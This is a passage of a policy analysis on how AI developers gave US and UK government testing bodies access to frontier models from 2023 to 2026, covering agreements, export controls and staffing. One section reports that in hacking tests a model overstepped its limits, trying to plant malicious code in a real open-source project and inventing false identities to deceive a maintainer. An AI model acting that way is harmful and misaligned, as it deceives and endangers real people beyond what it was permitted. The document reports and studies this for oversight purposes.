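The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made under the previous administration, to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the new administration's AI Action Plan.

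By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

| Measure | Joint tests, late 2024 | Work described in September 2025 | Agreements of May 2026 |
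|---|---|---|---|
| How early | Before release | Before release, including unfinished safeguards | Before release |
| How long | "A limited period" | Continuing, with daily contact at times | Not public |
| Safeguards | o1 lacked its full set | From none to full | Often reduced or removed |
| Internal information | Little sign of any | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, filter scores | Not public |
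| Right to publish | Two detailed reports by the testers | Accounts mainly by the developers | Not public |

The middle column relies mostly on Anthropic's account and may not describe other developers.

Until May 2026, the center's two existing partners deepened their cooperation while no other developer publicly signed an agreement. This fitted Michael Daniel's impression from cybersecurity that legal uncertainty mainly discourages newcomers. But the three newcomers then joined even though the center's legal basis had not improved, so something else must have changed.

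### An order that put other agencies in charge

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first offered it only to selected organizations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software. On June 2 President Trump responded to this new kind of risk with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

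- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", based on its hacking abilities;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that the White House shortened the period and added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

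Trump gave the center no named role in the new system. He put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and told them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The NSA's director would decide which models the system covered. Lutnick had called the center industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing, but no statute had assigned it that role, so a president could give much of it to other agencies without Congress.

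The order required the framework to include "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, and how officials could use what they received from developers. But under the order's final section, nobody could enforce these rules against the government in court, so a developer would still need a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that companies taking part could face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that storing such details in federal systems could attract hackers.

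A week after the order, administration officials told the center to pause publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The center could continue testing and could share results within the government. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work the center already did.

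The dispute was partly about who would lead on AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Lutnick also had a claim to lead, because his department housed both the center and the export control office.

Developers may keep sharing as much with the center when it pauses publication, and some may share more if they know that an embarrassing result will stay private. The pause mainly hurts the public and other researchers, who can no longer check the center's work.

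### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, in the second week of June. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Lutnick that effectively took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export license. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Disobeying the letter could bring civil or criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models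 for everyone.

The probable legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China but had never issued one this broad. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

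The stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been Amazon's report of a way to jailbreak Fable. Administration officials said Anthropic had not taken the report seriously.

Anthropic disagreed, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

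Anthropic, which had described the deepest cooperation with the center, was also the first developer to lose its best models to a government order. Its cooperation with one part of the Commerce Department did not protect it from another part. Companies in Project XL had a similar problem with the EPA.

However, there is no public evidence that officials used the center's test results against Anthropic. Doing so would have given other developers a strong reason to share less. The reported trigger was information from Amazon, which might have reached the government even if Anthropic had not signed an access agreement.

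On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later, and the models returned on July 1. According to DW, Anthropic promised in return to look actively for security risks and fix them, to cooperate on rules for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

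Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* credits researchers from the center with testing the filter. Anthropic also promised to expand early access for government evaluators, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer offering more access after a penalty, and the center's legal position had not changed.

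### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 and had been showing the model to officials for about a month. On June 26, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20.

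OpenAI complied with the process but publicly objected to it. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI complied because it thought this was the "strongest path to broader availability", according to its announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. It released the model generally on July 9, less than two weeks after the preview.

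Only part of this was access as the term is used here. Showing officials an unreleased model can help them test it, but letting them approve its customers is a much larger concession, because it gives them control over a product while they learn little about what the model can do. No public document shows a legal order behind the request, but two weeks earlier the government had demonstrated what it could do to a developer that displeased it.

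### The unpublished framework and the September pact

Officials finished the framework required by Trump's order on time, at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a set of cybersecurity tests that developers could choose to take. The administration did not release the text. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and attackers learn from it. But publishing a rule about when a developer must approach the government, or what happens if it doesn't, would not carry those risks.

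On September 29 Trump announced another agreement, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the companies agreed to keep strong internal controls and have outside auditors check them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it appeared to carry no penalties, and the companies could apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

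The pact resembled the White House commitments of 2023 in some ways. The companies again promised outside checks by people they chose, and the government again gained no clear right to test anything. As TechSpot described the pact, a developer could satisfy it without showing the center any model.

### Is the system licensing in practice?

The fullest case that the system amounts to licensing is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In his view, the administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argued that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps do together, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026 by the center-right Foundation for American Innovation,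 reached the same conclusion and called the system "de facto involuntary".

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that officials had given OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6, a White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing.

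That last claim goes further than the order's wording. The disclaimer states only that the section on testing does not authorize a licensing requirement, and another clause expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. Just Security argued that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow one. But export control law already allowed Lutnick to demand a license for foreign access. In Anthropic's case, that demand stopped all access because the company could not comply quickly while keeping its American users.

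The critics seem closer to the truth about how a developer has to behave, although "licensing" is not quite the right word. A licensing system normally has published standards, a deadline for decisions and some way to appeal. Here a developer may legally release a model without asking anyone but has to guess whether the Commerce Department will object, so a cautious company will probably consult officials first. Its reason for doing so is a power held by the Secretary of Commerce, which would remain if the center closed.

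### Why more developers cooperated

Four explanations have some support, and they fit different parts of the record.

Alarm about hacking explains developers' cooperation in the spring of 2026 better than their earlier cooperation. Mythos showed that a commercial model could find serious weaknesses in other people's software, and developers expected their own next models to do the same. This made testing by government specialists more useful, both for making a model safer and for sharing responsibility if something went wrong. But alarm about hacking cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 or why Anthropic gave the center so much in 2025.

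Fear of penalties best explains the concessions made after June 12, when Anthropic promised more cooperation to get its models back. It explains the agreements themselves less well, since all five developers had signed before then. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the May agreements came a day after news that the administration was considering preclearance of new models. One day is too short to negotiate three agreements, though the companies may have known about the discussions much earlier. They had also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Even with GPT-5.6, OpenAI had started working with officials before the export controls, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model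 release* (2026).

Commercial interest is hard to separate from either of these. A developer gains when testers find flaws in its product for free, and it may prefer one federal partner to many state regulators. OpenAI gave a commercial reason for limiting GPT-5.6, saying it expected cooperation to get the product to more customers sooner.

The companies emphasize trust in the center's technical staff as their reason for cooperating. Anthropic thanked the technical teams, naming their organizations, and OpenAI called the expertise of both bodies "critical". Companies have good reason to flatter a government, so their praise alone is weak evidence of trust. OpenAI's call in June 2026 to strengthen the center, which Gizmodo also reported, is slightly better evidence, because the company was asking for a more capable tester of its own products just as other officials were trying to take over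 the work. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to ask, since a familiar partner in the Commerce Department may be easier to deal with than the NSA.

Together these explanations account for why access rose even though the center's legal basis did not improve. The record is therefore strong evidence that legal fragility does not stop developers from giving deep access, but it may still have had a smaller effect. Anthropic and OpenAI might have shared more with a legally secure center, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI might have signed earlier than May 2026. The evidence covers only five developers and three years, during which the models, the president and the threat of penalties also changed.

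### What the secret terms conceal

The full agreements would help to settle some of this, but neither the center nor the developers have published them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell:

- whether a developer must supply every major model or may choose which ones the center sees;
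- how many days of testing it must allow, and whether it ever has to provide weights or internal documents;
- whether it can block publication of a finding;
- whether the center may pass results to export control officials or intelligence agencies;
- what Anthropic and OpenAI gained or gave up when they renegotiated.

The fourth point matters most for judging legal fragility. A clause that kept test results from export control officials would give developers much of the protection that the Trade Secrets Act does not clearly provide. Without such a clause, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has a reason not to disclose it, especially since June 2026.

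The figure of 40 evaluations is also less informative than it looks, because NIST did not list the models or say how many tests took place before release, how many used versions without safeguards, or how long the tests lasted. Even a full list would omit the requests that developers refused, and a weak legal basis would be most likely to show in those refusals.

Conner asked whether the August framework's terms prevent a developer from sharing an unreleased model with a foreign government. If they do, American officials could cut off the UK institute's early access to American models, no matter how secure the institute's legal position is in Britain.

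## What developers gave the UK institute from 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US officials had tested them. By mid-October it had reportedly dropped the request. A foreign government had interrupted the institute's access, though the institute's legal position and expertise had hardly changed in those weeks.

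Until then, the institute's access had mostly grown, through a change of government and a change of name. These are some of the models for which the timing is publicly known:

| Model | First released | When the institute received it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Before release |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Before release |
| New Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | October and December 2024 | Before release, with the US center |
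| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | After its first public release |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | June 2026 | Before release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Before release |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not before release |

### The Bletchley promises and a slow start

On November 2, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement was not a contract, and it set no deadline for supplying a model and no penalty for failing to supply one. The UK government acknowledged in the institute's founding paper that its research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems".

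In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not go through a separate process in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US center.

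Clegg preferred the US center even though it had not yet signed an access agreement with anybody. Meta apparently cared more about which government it dealt with than about which body had more experience. The other developers may have delayed mostly for practical reasons. The institute was five months old, and a developer that finishes a model shortly before launch has little time to set up secure access for outsiders.

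Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, two months before the company signed its agreement with the US center. The institute passed its results to the US center, so for a short time the center learned about an American company's unreleased model from the UK institute.

By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That number is weak evidence of early access, because the institute could test many models after their public release. TIME identified only three leading models that the institute had tested before release: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

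### A new government and a new name

The Labour Party won the general election of July 4, 2024. Its ministers soon shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, but they kept the institute. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute unreleased models for its joint tests with the US center.

Labour's election was a weak test of whether political turnover reduces cooperation. Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful models and put the institute on a statutory footing, so developers had little reason to expect the institute to close. They may have cooperated partly to influence the promised law. But access continued to grow even as Labour repeatedly delayed the bill.

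In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of its original subjects, and Kyle could drop it without a vote in Parliament. There is no sign that developers shared less afterwards. They may have found the narrower remit easier to work with, since the new US administration disliked government work on bias.

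On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, and it signed one with OpenAI in July 2025. Both were largely about using AI in public services and the wider economy. OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with the institute, but its memorandum was explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind signed a more specific agreement with the institute in December 2025, offering access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research on topics including how to monitor a model's written reasoning. None of the three companies publicly committed to a fixed testing period before each release.

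### When did Google share Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organized the letter. TIME reported that Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it publicly.

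Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute was among the outside bodies that had tested the model. It had labeled the March version "experimental", and it published fuller safety information before making the model generally available in June. If "release" means general availability, the institute may well have received the model in time. But the public could already use it in March, so people would have had access to any dangerous ability before the institute could report it.

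Google and 15 other companies made these promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. The phrase "if at all" makes it hard to argue that Google had to show the institute anything in advance. The complaint about Google's delay in publishing safety information was stronger.

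In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to be an earlier example. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had not done this before, but even that is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of early 2024.

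### What the institute did with its access

Developers changed their products in response to the institute's findings. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some with engineering changes and used others to train its filters. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that government testers' findings also informed changes to Anthropic's defenses. If testers first see a model after launch, the public is already exposed to any weaknesses they find.

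The institute also became more willing to name the models it tested. In May 2024 it reported that five models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colors. In April 2026 it reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* quoted the institute's assessment but wrongly called the institute a regulator.

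A month later the institute reported on a newer version, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic was therefore giving the institute successive versions of a model it considered too dangerous for general release, which is deeper access than a single test before launch.

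Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the institute ran 122 hacking tests with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off and internet access switched on. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported 19 unauthorized actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

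The institute published an incident report on August 4, within about a week of the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that both security controls and its model's behavior had contributed, paused some outside cyber evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring. On October 23 the two organizations published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported failures in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and noted that internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer was.

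The institute's investigation was unflattering to Anthropic. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the original test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. They found that it often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

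The institute depends on Anthropic's consent for access, but in this case that did not stop it from publishing serious criticism of Anthropic's model. It had an unusually strong reason to publish, though, because its own test had affected real people. Outsiders don't know whether it has softened or withheld other findings to protect its relationship with a developer.

The incident also shows developers that cooperation carries risks other than leaked secrets. Testers need a version of the model without safeguards, which can do more damage if they fail to contain it. A statute would not have prevented the mistake, but the institute says in its summary of the investigation (AISI, 2026) that it has since done extensive work on secure test environments and monitoring.

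### Did the June 2026 export controls interrupt access?

They probably did, for somewhere between two and a half and six weeks, but neither the institute nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed it.

The export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable arrived on June 12, 2026, after the institute had done its early testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16 that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both models before their release.

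The institute probably did not have an exemption. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described the restriction as covering all foreign governments, including close allies. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access, and that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this.

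The controls ended on July 1, and the institute had resumed testing Mythos 5 by July 25. Ticong noted that the institute could test the model even though Anthropic was still limiting it to selected US organizations. On July 8 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were still giving the institute their recent core models before deployment.

A gap of a few weeks in July matters less than one just before a launch. If the order had arrived a month earlier, the institute might have been unable to test Fable's safeguards while Anthropic could still change them.

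### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organizations on September 1 without first giving it to the institute. The Cabinet Office responded mildly, telling ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. British officials were more worried in private. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears that the US government would become the only one to review the most advanced models.

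A likely explanation emerged two weeks later, on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, was also among the officials who had told the US center in June to stop publishing.

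A senior US official said the US went first "because they're American companies." The official also wanted American computer systems to be secure before allies received a model that could attack them, which is a reasonable concern for a model like Mythos. The official said going first had been the policy for every new frontier model, but the institute had recently tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Either US officials had finished with that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

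Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Politico's report came two days later. The institute stood to lose access to early versions of models and versions without safeguards, neither of which it can buy.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for its decision on Mythos 5.1. It had paused some outside cyber tests after the July incident and may have wanted to see better containment first. This is plausible, but it does not explain the request to OpenAI. Anthropic might also have resented the publicity, although that fits poorly with its decision to coordinate publication with the institute in October. The company wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests that the decision was not entirely its own.

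*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the September message as an order, but most reports call it a request, and no legal instrument is public. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. The claim of a reversal therefore rests on one newspaper's reporting, and it is unclear whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1.

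Narayan had gained influence that summer, when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister and made him a minister attending Cabinet. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair's letter of September 4, was addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but in late October the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT. Ministers had evidently rearranged the departments without making the institute's position clear to outsiders. The White House's request reduced the institute's access, but this confusion does not seem to have done so.

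### A dependence that British law cannot remove

Parliament could make it illegal to sell an advanced AI model in Britain unless the institute had tested it first. Such a law would give American developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it could not exempt them from American law. If the Commerce Department refused an export license, a developer would have to keep its model out of Britain or risk prosecution at home. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, so most developers would probably give up British sales.

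The same problem arises without a formal order. After June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market within hours, so a request from the White House could be enough to make them comply.

In the worked example, the developer has to consider the intentions of two governments. Suppose it thinks the institute has a 95% chance of surviving each year and Washington has an 85% chance of continuing to allow access. If the two risks are independent, the relationship has about an 81% chance of lasting another year, just below the break-even rate of 83%. A statute that raised the institute's chance of survival to 99% would bring the combined chance to 84%, while a firm promise from Washington would instead bring it to 95%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the British government may gain more from a treaty or written understanding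 with the United States than from a statute.

British institutions were discussing this risk before September. In July, a Commons committee warned that Britain might be unable to count even on its allies for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, described access to frontier models as fragmented and decided case by case, mainly by the developers. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further, calling any British AI strategy that relied on the UK institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about the near term, but it did not remove the American veto that worried him.

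The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a permanent legal mandate, which the UK institute lacks, but this did not get it better access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. The UK institute had tested Mythos before its release. ENISA may have had less to offer Anthropic, however, because it is not a specialist AI testing body.

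### How the two countries compare

Until the summer of 2026, developers gave the UK institute at least as much as they gave the US center. After that, the US center had an advantage in timing, while the UK institute published more.

| Measure | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| How early | Before release from autumn 2024 | Before release from early 2024; interrupted in September 2026 |
| How long | Ongoing work with some developers; terms secret | Ongoing work with some developers; terms secret |
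| Safeguards | From none to full | From none to full |
| Internal information | Anthropic's safeguard designs and filter scores | The same, plus reasoning from OpenAI's monitoring models |
| Right to publish | Paused by officials in June 2026 | Detailed criticism of a named model in October 2026 |

Neither body has a statute, so a statute cannot explain the differences. There are at least four other candidates.

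Money and expertise probably explain the institute's early lead. It started with £100 million, when Congress was offering the US center up to $10 million, and in 2026 Bloomberg still described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it had more overall capacity than the US center. Because the institute used its money to acquire expertise, the effects of the two cannot be separated here.

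Political backing is less consistently linked to access. Prime ministers from both main parties supported the UK institute, and a minister's lobbying apparently restored its access in October 2026. But Anthropic deepened its work with the US center in early 2025, when the center's political support was at its lowest. Backing may matter most when another part of government is trying to block access.

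The last candidate explanation is distance from enforcement, which could increase or reduce access. The British government cannot easily take an American model off the market, so a developer has less reason to fear what British officials will do with a bad result, but also less reason to keep them happy. For most of the period, developers were at least as open with the British as with the Americans, which fits the first effect. After the June controls, Anthropic promised earlier access to the US government and then held Mythos 5.1 back from the institute. This fits the second effect, although it involves only one developer over a few months.

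Comparing the two bodies cannot show how much each of the four explanations matters, because all four factors differ between the countries. Changes within one country are more informative. The institute's access fell in September 2026, although its funding, expertise and legal status were about the same as in August. The American request is by far the best explanation for that fall. No similar event isolates the effect of money or expertise, because both changed gradually while the models and the politics were also changing.

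Neither country has given its testing body a statutory basis, so the comparison also cannot settle the main dispute, which is how much more, if anything, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have shared with a body that had one.

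## Staff, leadership and testing know-how in the two bodies

Developers say they value the testers' expertise, and a small number of people hold most of it. A government can lose those people while keeping the testing body open. The US center lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026, although its list of tasks barely changed. The UK institute had far more money and steadier political support, but several of its scientific leaders had also left by November 2026.

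### Three US directors in eighteen months

Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office. Later that month, journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them probationary employees, who are recent hires and much easier to dismiss than established staff. The center was little more than a year old, so it probably had an unusually high share of recent hires.

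NIST dismissed far fewer people than the reports had suggested, but the threat of dismissal still gave specialists a reason to accept other offers. There seems to be no public count of how many left, so outsiders have to judge the loss from the center's later work. That summer its testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions, so at least some skilled people had stayed.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he was out within days. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration over military use of its models. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relayed a report that the White House had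 pushed Burns out four days after he started. Sources in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead said that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

If the *Post* was right about the reason, Burns's removal could harm the center's expertise long after the initial disruption ends. Many people who know how to test the most capable models learned to do it at one of a few developers. If the White House rejects candidates over disputes with their former employers, the center has far fewer people to choose from, and researchers at any developer have to consider that their company could be the next one in a dispute.

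A former Anthropic employee in charge of testing rival companies' unreleased models could also have a real conflict of interest, but there are other ways to handle one. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined the institute, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, Hansen reported. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but Quartz noted that the department gave no reason for his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only three weeks earlier, became acting head of the center. Commerce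 expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

None of this visibly discouraged developers from signing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on May 5, about two weeks after Fall became director. He can't have done much of the negotiating, so other officials must have continued the talks as directors changed.

### Moving the center's leaders closer to the White House

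In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce showed why the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

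A month later, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story did not identify the office, so this could be a milder form of the October plan or a separate request.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions about dangers such as bioweapons, or that the center might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

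The case for prominence is reasonable, because being in the Commerce Department had not helped the center. Trump's June order did not name a role for it. When the White House later announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, it did not list the center among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS. The case for money is weaker, because Congress sets the center's budget and the White House can only ask for more.

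The critics can point to June, when Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to pause publication. The three officials would now report partly to him. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. But an official whose superior can end their White House posting at any time has an obvious reason to word unwelcome findings carefully.

A testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish unflattering findings. Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. The institute had Downing Street's support from the start, yet in October 2026 it published an unflattering investigation of Mythos 5. For developers, it matters more who sees the results and what those people can do with them. A British adviser who learned of a dangerous ability could do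 little to an American company. Cairncross, by contrast, has already helped decide which models foreign testers may see.

### How the UK institute hires and keeps staff

The UK institute had 14 researchers in 2023, when it was still the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI*. The New York Times had put the total at roughly 100 a month earlier, perhaps because it counted only technical staff. The institute grew quickly without a statute and through a change of government.

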